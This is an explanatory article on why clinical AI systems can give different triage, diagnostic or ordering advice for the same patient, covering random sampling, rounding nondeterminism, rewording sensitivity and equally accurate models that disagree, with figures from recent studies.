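# Arbitrariness in AI-assisted clinical decisions and the ethics of lottery-like outcomes

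## What would it mean for a clinical AI to treat a patient arbitrarily?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that helps decide what is wrong with a patient, how soon the patient needs care, or what to do next. Its answer for the same patient can change because of different wording, a second run of the same program, or a hospital's choice of one model over another that is just as accurate. These outcomes resemble lottery results, and whether they wrong the patient is as much a question for medicine, philosophy and law as for computer science.

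*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Oxford trial in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and said what care they would seek, most of them with a chatbot's help. In one example, two participants described the same condition, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is potentially fatal bleeding around the brain. Both consulted GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, shows what they typed. One described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, fluids and painkillers, with a doctor only if the symptoms lasted or got worse. The other described the "worst headache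 ever", said twice that it had come on suddenly, and also mentioned the stiff neck and the light. GPT-4o advised that person to go to an emergency room at once.

The difference in advice in this example had at least some medical basis. Both people were working from the same facts, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which doctors treat as an important clue in a severe headache. The advice to rest was still bad, since a stiff neck and pain from light are warning signs of meningitis however the headache began, and the chatbot could have asked about the onset. Bean told the newspaper that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do.

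A stricter test would use equivalent queries, meaning two descriptions of a patient that carry the same clinical information in different words or layout. If the advice still differed, the decision would be arbitrary in the sense that matters most here: it would turn on something that gives no medical reason for the difference. (Philosophers and lawyers also use the word in other senses.)

### Where AI enters clinical decisions

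Many people now use clinical AI without a clinician. ChatGPT receives more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, and in January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that advises people on, among other things, how soon to seek care. As Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the service's errors can reach patients with no clinician in between.

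Hospitals and clinics use other systems. Triage tools collect information from patients before they arrive or help the nurse who receives them. Risk scores rank patients by likely need, and image classifiers label scans and slides. If a hospital allows it, agents can also act on their output, for instance by ordering a blood test. Someone using a chatbot at home at night may have nobody to check its answers, whereas a radiologist can check a scan that a program has labelled.

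Much of the recent evidence on changing answers concerns triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Most emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (the patient needs resuscitation) to level 5 (not urgent). Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on a simpler scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

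Under-triage means assigning less urgent care than the reference standard calls for, and over-triage means assigning more. Under-triage is the more dangerous error because it can delay treatment that would have saved a life. Over-triage mostly wastes time and money, though enough of it will overcrowd an emergency department. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. The 2% figure came from a study with an unusually strict definition.

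### Three ways the answer can vary

Rerun variation, the simplest kind to picture, occurs when someone enters the same text into the same model twice and gets two different answers. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, write their replies piece by piece, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each piece. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all of the variation. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran 500 vignettes (short written cases) through one model twice at temperature zero, and about 0.4% received a different urgency level the second time.

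Rewording variation occurs when the same model gives different answers to equivalent queries that are worded differently. To measure it, researchers have to exclude rerun variation. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) gave each model a multiple-choice question and recorded the option it rated most probable, without any random draw. They also kept the options in a fixed order, so that only the changed wording of the case could change the answer. Tone can matter too. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had patients' messages rewritten in a more colourful or anxious style, and the models' advice shifted more than physicians' did.

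The remaining source of variation is the choice of model. Models that are equally accurate overall can give different answers about the same patient, which is called predictive multiplicity. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) studied this in systems that read medical images. For each combination of image collection and network design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. Almost none of the copies had statistically significant differences in accuracy, yet some patients' diagnoses depended on which copy read their images.

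That is troubling because Lockfisch's 50 copies were equally accurate, so there was usually no better one to choose. Commercial chatbots, by contrast, often differ in quality, which is a good reason to prefer one over another. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a comparison on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference urgency level in 77.3% of its answers and Grok 4.1 in 63.3%. A patient who gets poor advice from the weaker product can complain about its quality.

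Patients also can't easily notice predictive multiplicity, because a hospital usually installs one AI image reader and its patients never learn what an equally good one would have reported. With a chatbot, by contrast, anyone can repeat or rephrase a question and see whether the advice changes.

In practice, the sources of variation occur together. The two Oxford participants used different words, but each also received a single reply from a system whose replies can vary by chance. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that the reason for the contrast is unknown. Sending each message twenty times would have helped to identify it. If the first message had always drawn "rest" and the second "emergency", the content of the messages would explain the contrast. A mixture of replies to both messages would suggest chance.

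### Inconsistent, wrong or biased

People who object to an AI system's unreliability may mean any of several faults. Suppose four systems see the same 100 patients. Forty need the emergency department, forty can safely wait, and for the other twenty, doctors would accept either answer. Each group is half women and half men, and each system gets every case twice, in equivalent words.

| Invented system | Answers that change the second time | Wrong answers the first time | Of these, women / men |
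|---|---|---|---|
| Sends everyone to the emergency department | 0 | 40 | 20 / 20 |
| Tosses a coin for the twenty patients for whom either answer is acceptable, and is right about the rest | about 10 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Tosses a coin for ten women and ten men who do have one right answer, and gives everyone else a fixed, acceptable answer | about 10 | about 10 | about 5 / 5 |
| Always tells ten women who need the emergency department to wait, and gives everyone else a fixed, acceptable answer | 0 | 10 | 10 / 0 |

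(Two tosses of a fair coin differ half the time, so twenty coin-toss patients yield about ten changed answers.)

The system that sends everyone to the emergency department is perfectly consistent and often wrong. The system that fails ten women is just as consistent, and it is as accurate as the one that chooses at random for patients who have one right answer. But its errors all fall on one group, and none of the ten women could get a correct answer by asking again. The system that chooses at random between two acceptable answers makes no errors, even though two medically identical patients may leave with different plans.

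If only one answer is right and a system has given two different answers to the same case, at least one of them was wrong. But giving the same answer every time doesn't show that the answer is right. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, 25 of the 50 test cases needed the emergency department immediately, so a rule that sent every patient there would be consistent but wrong half the time.

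Real triage tools can come close to treating patients arbitrarily. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote et al., 2026) compared two tools meant for patients. One relied entirely on a language model, and the other used a statistical formula to set the urgency level and a language model to handle the text. Over 20 runs of each of 40 vignettes, the formula gave the same level every time, while the language model gave its most common level in 85% of runs on average. But on 10,030 hospital records, the formula-based tool matched the recorded level in 42.8% of cases, compared with 57.5% for the language model, and under-triaged 29.8% of patients, compared with 13.1%.

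Some of those mismatches may not be errors, because the nurses who recorded the levels had seen the patients and their vital signs, while the tools lacked that information. But this disadvantage applied to both tools, and the researchers tested the formula on the same records they had used to fit it, which should have made it look more accurate.

Bias is also distinct from inconsistency. Young and Matthews gave five models pairs of vignettes that were identical except for the patient's gender and first name. Nemotron-3-Super changed the urgency level in 43.8% of pairs, by far the most, but the changes disadvantaged women and men almost equally often. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed it in only 12.0% of pairs, but those changes disadvantaged the woman about twice as often as the man. A hospital that chose the model with fewer changes would have chosen the one whose changes were more skewed against women.

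### Measuring change and agreement

The usual measure of inconsistency is the flip rate, the share of cases, or of repeated trials, in which the answer changes although the clinical facts do not. Counting cases can give a very different result from counting trials. Suppose ten patients are each described in ten new ways, and exactly one rewording per patient changes the answer. The flip rate is then 10% of trials but 100% of patients. Alkaeed and colleagues report both the average share of rewordings that change the answer and a worst-case score for whether any version of a question turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The average is closer to the risk for a patient who will type one message, while the worst-case score better indicates whether a right answer depended on the wording.

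Somebody also has to decide what counts as a different answer. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reused cases from the ChatGPT Health test, including one of a person with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. They ran six models twice each on one message written as a patient would write it. When the message ended by asking for a single letter, all 12 answers were the letter for the emergency department. When the models could reply in prose, one automated judge scored only 3 of the 12 replies as "emergency department now" and a second judge scored 6. The rest were scored as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours".

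The prose replies told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if checking was impossible. Part of what looks like a dramatic reversal may therefore come from the scoring, but the design makes it impossible to tell how much, because the letters and the prose came from separate runs.

Kappa answers a related question: how well do two sets of answers agree, once we allow for the agreement that chance alone would produce? The formula is

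kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters assess the same patients and each sends half to the emergency department. If they decided independently, they would both say "emergency" for a quarter of patients and both say "wait" for another quarter, so chance agreement is 50%. If they agree on 80% of patients, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

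The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the others. If both raters send 90% of patients to the emergency department, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so the same observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

Because triage levels are ordered, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a miss by several levels more than a miss by one. Grok 4.1 could therefore reach a weighted kappa of 0.84 in the respiratory comparison with 63.3% exact matches. This kappa measures accuracy, because it compares the model's answers with a reference answer. A kappa of 0.84 between two runs of the same model would measure consistency, and the model could still be wrong about most of its patients.

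We can't tell from these numbers alone what a patient is owed. If a system under-triages a woman because she is a woman, she has grounds for complaint without any theory of arbitrariness, and so does a man who gets plainly bad advice. It is harder to say whether patients have a complaint if their care depended on a rerun, the wording of the input, or a hospital's choice between equally accurate models. The answer may differ among these cases, and it is also unclear whether any complaint would be against the company that trained the model, the hospital that installed it, the clinician who relied on it, or nobody.

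## Why can the same patient get different answers?

The same patient can get different answers because of a random draw, a rounding error, a difference in wording, or an accident in how the model was trained. Each of these changes a number inside the program, and the answer changes when that number crosses a threshold. Whether the patient can blame anyone depends partly on the cause.

### Random draws

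Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

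Suppose that the next token will settle a patient's triage, and that only two tokens have any real chance: "emergency" and "wait". Then only the gap between their scores matters:

probability of "emergency" = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap / temperature))

If the gap is 0.85 in favour of "emergency", the patient has a 70% chance of hearing "emergency" at temperature 1. A lower temperature widens the gap, so at 0.5 the chance rises to about 85%. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the program takes the token with the highest score instead, and the patient hears "emergency" every time.

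At temperature 1, two identical requests would get different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). At temperature 0.5, they would differ about 26% of the time. The gap is 0.85 in both runs, so the model's assessment of the patient is the same even when the answers differ.

A program generates the draws from a starting number called a seed, so they aren't strictly random. Anyone who fixes the seed, the model, the input and the computing conditions can replay a run exactly. People who use a commercial chatbot can't do this, and developers may not be able to either. According to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, a developer's temperature setting has no effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

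Real replies contain many tokens, and each token drawn becomes part of the text the model uses to compute its next scores. If a reply happens to open with migraine, the rest will probably be about migraine too. Hydari and Iqbal focus mainly on agents, where a different token can lead to a different action. In a hospital, an agent might order a different blood test.

They also point out that a second run often isn't a true repeat. The system may have retrieved a different web page or drawn on an earlier conversation, so the model receives different input even though the user typed the same words. Or the company may have switched to a new version of the model, which can score the same input differently.

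### Rounding errors

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but the same input can still produce different replies because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, if a computer keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

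A language model's scores come from very large sums of this kind. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributed changes in the order of addition between runs to the scheduling of a graphics processor's many parallel calculations. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, rejects that as the main explanation. The company's engineers ran the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one processor and got exactly the same result each time.

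One explanation is batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The server's software splits up the sums differently depending on that number, so a patient's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The developers of SGLang, a widely used server program, accept this explanation in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

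To measure the effect, the Thinking Machines engineers asked a large model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the engineers replaced the software routines with ones whose order of addition doesn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

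Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, so the difference would have harmed nobody, but the same thing can happen wherever two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan's examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, and the two replies diverged from that point.

Yuan's team also tested 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, all at temperature 0. Across these combinations, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so an early difference can grow. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, that model's accuracy did not vary.

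Rounding can change a model's preferred token when the top two scores are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's preferred tokens when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%). At all 62, the gap between the top two scores was below 0.05, and only 4.3% of all steps had a gap that small. The largest shift in this test was 0.086, far too small to overturn the 0.85 in the triage example.

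A long reply is more likely to change somewhere, though. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, a 300-token reply would have a 43% chance of containing at least one change. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of whole answers to school mathematics problems differed in at least one token. Most of these differences probably affect only the phrasing. In the triage study by Young and Matthews, only about 0.4% of urgency levels changed on a second run at temperature 0.

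### Different words

Changing the wording can change the scores even without any randomness. A model computes the scores from all the text it is given, so any change to that text can widen or narrow the gap between them. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that two descriptions with the same medical meaning will produce the same scores.

Suppose someone rewords the query in the triage example without changing its meaning, and the gap falls from 0.85 to −0.15. The chance of "emergency" then drops from 70% to 46% at temperature 1, while at temperature 0 the answer switches from always "emergency" to always "wait".

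Removing randomness therefore doesn't stop rewording from changing the advice, and here it makes the advice differ more often. Two people who sent the two versions would get different advice about half the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0. A hospital that tested its system at temperature 0 by rerunning each query would get the same answer each time and wouldn't detect the effect of rewording.

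A shift of 1.0 is realistic. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) measured the gap between a medical model's scores for "yes" and "no" when it answered questions about chest X-rays. On one collection of images, rewording the question moved the gap by 1.63 on average and flipped the answer for 14.6% of questions. On another, the figures were 1.08 and 13.6%.

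Some shifts were much larger. The model favoured "yes" by 8.75 when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs), but favoured "no" by 0.625 when asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same image. The researchers traced part of this shift to a single internal feature, a pattern of activity in the network, which was inactive for the original question and strongly active for the reworded one. When they removed the feature's contribution, the model favoured "yes" by 2.0 on the reworded question. This reversed only 28% of the shift, so other parts of the network must have contributed too.

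*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested nine models on the researchers' own computers at temperature 0. Between 3% and 37% of rewordings changed the answer, depending on the model and the image collection. Swapping in a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed the answer 6–8% of the time. Changing the question's framing, for instance from "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?", changed it 25–35% of the time.

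A model can have a low flip rate partly because it pays little attention to the patient's X-ray. This probably explains some of the consistency of MedGemma-27B, one of the steadier models. When the researchers replaced the X-rays with a blank grey image, it still gave the same answer to 85% of questions. The smaller MedGemma-4B flipped about twice as often on these questions but kept its answer only 66% of the time with the blank image.

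### A different copy of the model

Many image classifiers take no typed question and involve no random draw, so neither wording nor sampling can change their output. The result can still depend on which copy of the classifier the hospital installed. To measure how often it does, Lockfisch and colleagues used 50 copies, alike except for some random starting values, for each of 20 combinations of five image collections and four network designs. They used another 500 models for an experiment on network size, for a total of 1,500.

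The copies may have been equally accurate even where their test results differed. On breast ultrasound, the accuracy of one design's copies differed by up to 16%, but the researchers had only 78 images for validation and 156 for the final test, so chance could explain even that difference. Using confidence intervals, they could distinguish only two of the 1,000 copies in the main experiment from the best copy of their kind.

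A more sensitive test, which compares two models image by image, showed differences between many more of the copies. For abdominal CT scans and a design called ConvNeXt, only 12.2% of the other copies were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. This weakens the claim that the copies were interchangeable. But the top score out of 50 is usually due in part to luck, which exaggerates the best copy's lead. A developer also couldn't have reliably identified that copy in advance, because scores on the validation images did not predict scores on the test images well.

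Lockfisch's team called an image unstable if even one of the 50 copies disagreed with the rest. By that standard, 1.2% of blood-cell images were unstable with ConvNeXt, and 50% of breast ultrasound images were unstable with another design, EfficientNetB2. Two copies picked at random disagreed much less often. Two ConvNeXt copies agreed on 99.63% of the blood-cell images, and two EfficientNetB2 copies agreed on 89.4% of the ultrasound images, so a hospital that swapped one EfficientNetB2 copy for another would have changed about one ultrasound reading in ten.

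To grade the instability of each image, the researchers asked how likely two randomly chosen copies were to agree about it. Suppose 40 copies call a lump benign and 10 call it malignant. There are 50 × 49 = 2,450 ways to pick one copy and then another, and in 40 × 39 + 10 × 9 = 1,650 of them the two agree, which is 67.3%. But even a 25–25 split would produce 49.0% agreement, the lowest possible with two answers, so the measure adjusts for that minimum:

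adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − minimum agreement) / (1 − minimum agreement)

For the lump, this gives (0.673 − 0.490) / (1 − 0.490), or 0.36. The score ranges from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. If just one of the 50 votes differs from the rest, the score is 0.92, which is low enough for the image to count as unstable.

Disagreement was highest on the images that the copies often got wrong, partly because when there are only two possible answers, two copies can't disagree unless one of them is wrong. If a share p of the copies read an image correctly, two random copies disagree about it with a probability of roughly 2p(1 − p), which is zero when all the copies are right and highest when half of them are.

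Lockfisch and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the disagreement rate across a whole collection should roughly equal the error rate, provided that the share of copies that give an answer matches how often that answer is right. EfficientNetB2 fits this well on breast ultrasound, where its copies were wrong on 11.5% of images on average and disagreed on 10.6%.

However, the chance that two copies disagree, 2p(1 − p), is also zero when every copy is wrong. On chest X-rays, even the best ConvNeXt copy made errors in about 17% of its readings, yet two random copies disagreed in only about 3%, so the copies were mostly making the same mistakes. Passing disputed images to a human, as Lockfisch's team proposes, would not catch these shared mistakes.

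Making the network larger reduced disagreement where it also improved accuracy. On breast ultrasound, a larger version of EfficientNet raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of stable images by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, neither figure changed much, but about 5% of the images switched between stable and unstable. An upgrade can therefore change which patients get an unstable reading even when the overall figures barely change.

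Hospitals also choose between different kinds of algorithm, and these can disagree more widely. In *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026) trained five common algorithms on the records of Covid-19 patients from five Brazilian hospitals to predict who would die. Their overall scores were almost identical. Given one patient who died and one who survived, each algorithm ranked the one who died as higher risk about 85% or 86% of the time. For 66.5% of the test patients, all five algorithms were correct, and for 11.5%, all five were wrong. For the remaining 22%, some algorithms were correct and others were wrong.

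### The multiverse of risk scores

Statisticians knew about this problem well before the current wave of medical AI. In 2001 Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give conflicting but plausible accounts of the same event. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject and traces the effect to developers' choices. Some choices are deliberate, such as using a simple model because doctors can understand it. Others follow convention, and some, like the random seed, are arbitrary.

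In medicine, much of the earlier work concerned risk scores, formulas that estimate a patient's chance of some outcome from facts such as age and blood pressure. A patient's estimate depends partly on which people happened to be in the study used to build the formula. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) simulated 1,000 research teams that each built a model from a different sample of 100 people from the same population. The estimated average risk across the population was fairly stable, falling between 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of the models. But for one person whose true risk was about 0.5, the estimates ranged from 0.14 to 0.85.

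Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) found the same thing in real data in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*. They used the records of 40,830 heart attack patients to build a model that predicted death within 30 days. To see what other models they might have built, they repeatedly resampled the records and rebuilt the model each time. For someone with an estimated risk of 0.2 in the original model, the rebuilt models gave estimates between 0.15 and 0.25. When the team started from only 500 of the patients, of whom 35 had died, the range for such a person was about 0 to 0.8.

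A standard check would not have revealed the difference in stability. The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk was 0.82 for the small study and 0.80 for the large one, so the less stable model looked slightly better. The obvious remedy for this kind of instability is more data. But Lockfisch's copies all learned from the same images, so differences in sampling did not cause their disagreements.

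### Why borderline cases change most

All four causes shift a score or a probability, and a small shift changes the answer only if the case was already close to the line between two answers. The table extends the triage example to patients with different gaps. The shifts in the last two columns are both away from "emergency".

| Gap in favour of "emergency" | Chance that two runs differ at temperature 1 | Answer at temperature 0 | Same, after a rounding shift of 0.05 | Same, after a rewording that lowers the gap by 1.0 |
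|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 50% | emergency | wait | wait |
| 0.85 | 42% | emergency | emergency | wait |
| 3.00 | 9% | emergency | emergency | emergency |

Retraining a model can also change a patient's answer. Riley and colleagues checked how often an alternative model would put a patient on the other side of a 10% risk threshold. When the models were trained on the full data, this was rare except for patients whose estimated risk was very close to 10%. When they were trained on 500 patients, it affected a much wider range of estimated risks, and some people with an estimated risk of 20% had a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold under a different model.

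Patients with clear medical needs can be affected too, not just those doctors might disagree about. The gap measures how strongly the model favours one answer, not how clear the patient's case is, so a weak model can have a narrow gap even for a patient who plainly needs an ambulance. A wide gap doesn't guarantee a stable answer either. The X-ray model favoured "yes" by 8.75, which no one would have called borderline, but a small change of wording reversed its answer.

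### Fair to groups, unstable for individuals

Developers often check whether a model makes errors equally often for different groups, such as women and men. Two models can both pass that test and still disagree about individual patients. For example, each might misread the scans of 10 out of 100 women and 10 out of 100 men, with no patient misread by both. Both models are 90% accurate for each sex, but the reading for 40 of the 200 patients depends on which model the hospital bought.

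Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, use a similar two-model illustration and prove how much equally accurate models can disagree in the worst case. With an error rate of 10%, ten models could be equally accurate overall and for every group, and still leave no patient on whom all ten agreed. This would require that no two models are wrong about the same patient. The chest X-ray results suggest that real models are often much more alike.

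Correcting a model for group fairness can increase the instability. Long's team trained models to predict students' performance, varying only the random seed, and the models mostly agreed. When the team applied a standard fairness correction to each model, the gap between groups shrank and accuracy fell slightly. But for 20% of the students, the models were now almost evenly split on the prediction. One reason is that a fairness rule can exclude the most accurate cut-off and leave two others that are equally good. The prediction for anyone whose score lies between those two then depends on which one the developer picks.

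Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, found the same pattern without any correction. They trained 101 models on resampled versions of COMPAS, a US dataset that researchers use to predict whether people will reoffend. Error rates differed little by race on average, but for nearly a quarter of the people the models split about evenly. In another dataset, on adults' incomes, predictions were less stable for men than for women. Neither Cooper's team nor Long's used medical records, so the size of these effects in clinics may differ. But in clinics too, a group's error rate is the share of its members a model gets wrong, so it stays the same if the model gets the same number of different members wrong.

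## How often does the answer change when the patient does not?

In tests that kept the clinical facts the same, the answer changed in anywhere from 0.4% to 100% of cases. The low figure comes from a commercial model that assigned triage levels twice at temperature 0. The high one comes from a small open model that placed hospital orders at temperature 0.7, where a task counted as changed if the orders differed between any two of five runs. The tests vary so much in model, task, temperature and method of counting that no single rate describes clinical AI as a whole.

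### Repeating a triage case

The 0.4% comes from Young and Matthews' repeat test of Gemini-3-Flash. Only 2 of the 499 usable pairs of answers differed, both between level 3 and level 4. With so few changes, the estimate is imprecise, and their 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 1.4%. They did not repeat the test on their other four models.

The same model's answers changed much more often when a medically meaningless detail was altered. The researchers replaced each patient's first name with another from the same gender and racial group, such as Aaliyah for Keisha, and the urgency level changed in 18.5% of 9,346 vignettes. Some of those changes may be due to the servers rather than the names, because the original and renamed vignettes ran on different companies' servers. When both versions ran on the same service, changing the name and gender together altered only 11.7% of levels.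 DeepSeek-V3.1 gives a cleaner comparison because all versions of its vignettes ran on one service. A new name changed its level in 9.9% of vignettes, but without a repeat test we don't know how much of that would have occurred from rerunning the same vignettes.

The language-model triage tool that Heerschap and colleagues tested, based on GPT-5.2, varied far more. Over 20 runs per vignette, it gave its most common urgency level in 85% of runs and its most common advice to the patient, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, in 95%. So part of the variation affected only the level shown to clinicians. Some of the variation may also reflect different input, because the tool questioned a simulated patient, also played by GPT-5.2, whose replies could differ between runs.

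Diagnoses also varied in a separate stress test, in which the researchers ran four cases each of stroke, heart attack and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) 20 times per case. The tool named the right condition as its main diagnosis in 63 of 80 runs for stroke, 58 for heart attack and 44 for pulmonary embolism. None of these totals is a multiple of 20, so for each condition, at least one case received the right main diagnosis in some runs but not in others.

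### Agents that place orders

An agent has more chances to vary than a model that picks one of five levels, because it must look up records, decide whether to act and write out the order. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models as agents. The models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, have about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. They used versions compressed to four bits per parameter, which can run on one consumer graphics card.

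The study used 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a test built on real, de-identified patient records. In some tasks, the agent must record a blood pressure or refer a patient to a surgeon. In others, it must order magnesium or potassium if the patient's last blood test showed a low level. Each model attempted each task five times at temperature 0.05 and five times at 0.7, for 1,000 runs in total.

At temperature 0.7, Llama placed an order in at least one run on 43 of the tasks. On all 43, its orders differed across the five runs:

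- On 26 tasks, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. (On some tasks, placing no order can be correct.)
- On 28 tasks, the clinical content differed, for instance a dose, a recorded value or the code for a test.
- On 12 tasks, it sent the orders to different addresses on the hospital's record system.

The groups overlap. The address matters because when the researchers sent the same order to two of the addresses, the record system accepted it at one and rejected it at the other. MedAgentBench doesn't carry out orders and reports success to the agent whenever the text is readable, so the agent had no way to notice the mistake.

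Some of the differences in content were plain errors. For a blood pressure of 118/77, Llama entered "118/77" under the code for the upper reading in one run. In two others it used the code for the lower reading, entering 118 in one and 77 in the other. In a magnesium task, one run ordered a gram of the drug and another only recorded an observation.

MedAgentBench's pass or fail score often hid these differences. On 22 of the 43 tasks, Llama got the same score in all five runs even though its orders differed. Across both models and temperatures there were 38 such tasks. On 36 of them the agent failed every time, but in different ways. On the other two it always passed, and its orders differed only in the wording of a label.

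Llama passed only 18% of its runs at this temperature, so we can't tell from these results whether a competent agent would place different orders for the same patient. The researchers acknowledge this limit: "The protocol transfers; the rates do not." To check whether compression caused the variation, they reran Qwen at temperature 0.7 with eight bits per parameter. Its orders differed on 12 of 22 tasks, compared with 10 of 20 at four bits, so milder compression didn't eliminate the variation.

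### Why the number of runs matters

A rate such as "changed at least once in five runs" rises with the number of runs, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model sends a patient to the emergency department in 90% of runs and tells the patient to wait in the other 10%. Two runs will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). For a larger number of runs, m, the chance of seeing both answers is

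chance of at least one change = 1 − 0.9^m − 0.1^m

This gives 41% for five runs and 88% for twenty. The problem would look almost five times as common in a study that ran this model twenty times as in one that ran it twice.

Pairwise disagreement, the share of all pairs of runs that differ, avoids this because its expected value is 18% here however many runs the researchers do. It is also more relevant when two identical patients each get one answer. The at-least-once rate is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how many of its cases are unstable at all.

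Bellibatlu and colleagues report both measures, and so does *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), which tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It searched patients' records and then answered 1,800 questions, such as which drug the patient would receive next or whether the patient would die in hospital. The researchers ran the model five times with identical settings.

| Model and task | Two runs differ | At least one change in five runs |
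|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, orders, temperature 0.05 | 8% | 15% (3 of 20 tasks) |
| Qwen3-4B, orders, temperature 0.7 | 29% | 50% (10 of 20 tasks) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, orders, temperature 0.05 | 33% | 52% (11 of 21 tasks) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, orders, temperature 0.7 | 78% | 100% (43 of 43 tasks) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, score on questions about records | 10% | 19% |

The rows for Qwen and Llama exclude tasks on which the model never placed an order. Both models varied more at the higher temperature, but even their pairwise rates can't be compared fairly with each other, because they cover different sets of tasks.

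The last row counts changes in each question's score, which can stay the same when the answer changes. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer changed at least once on 29% of questions, so on about 10% of questions the answer changed but the score didn't. The average score stayed between 59.3% and 59.6% in all five runs, so a hospital that checked only the average would think the model was almost perfectly stable.

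Differences in what the model found in its searches explain little of this. When the researchers gave it a fixed selection of the records, the score still changed at least once on 15.5% of questions. But many of the questions require predictions that nobody could make with certainty, so these rates may not apply to advice about what a patient should do.

Other triage studies use different measures. If the runs for each vignette fell into at most two triage levels, the 85% from Heerschap and colleagues would correspond to a pairwise disagreement of 16% to 27%. Gemini-3-Flash's 0.4% is a pairwise rate for the same kind of decision, with cases from the same hospital database. But Gemini read one fixed text at temperature 0, while the GPT-5.2 tool held a conversation first, so the gap doesn't show that Gemini is the steadier model. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a triage method based on web search changed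 its answer at least once in ten runs on 13 of 50 scenarios, which is not a pairwise rate.

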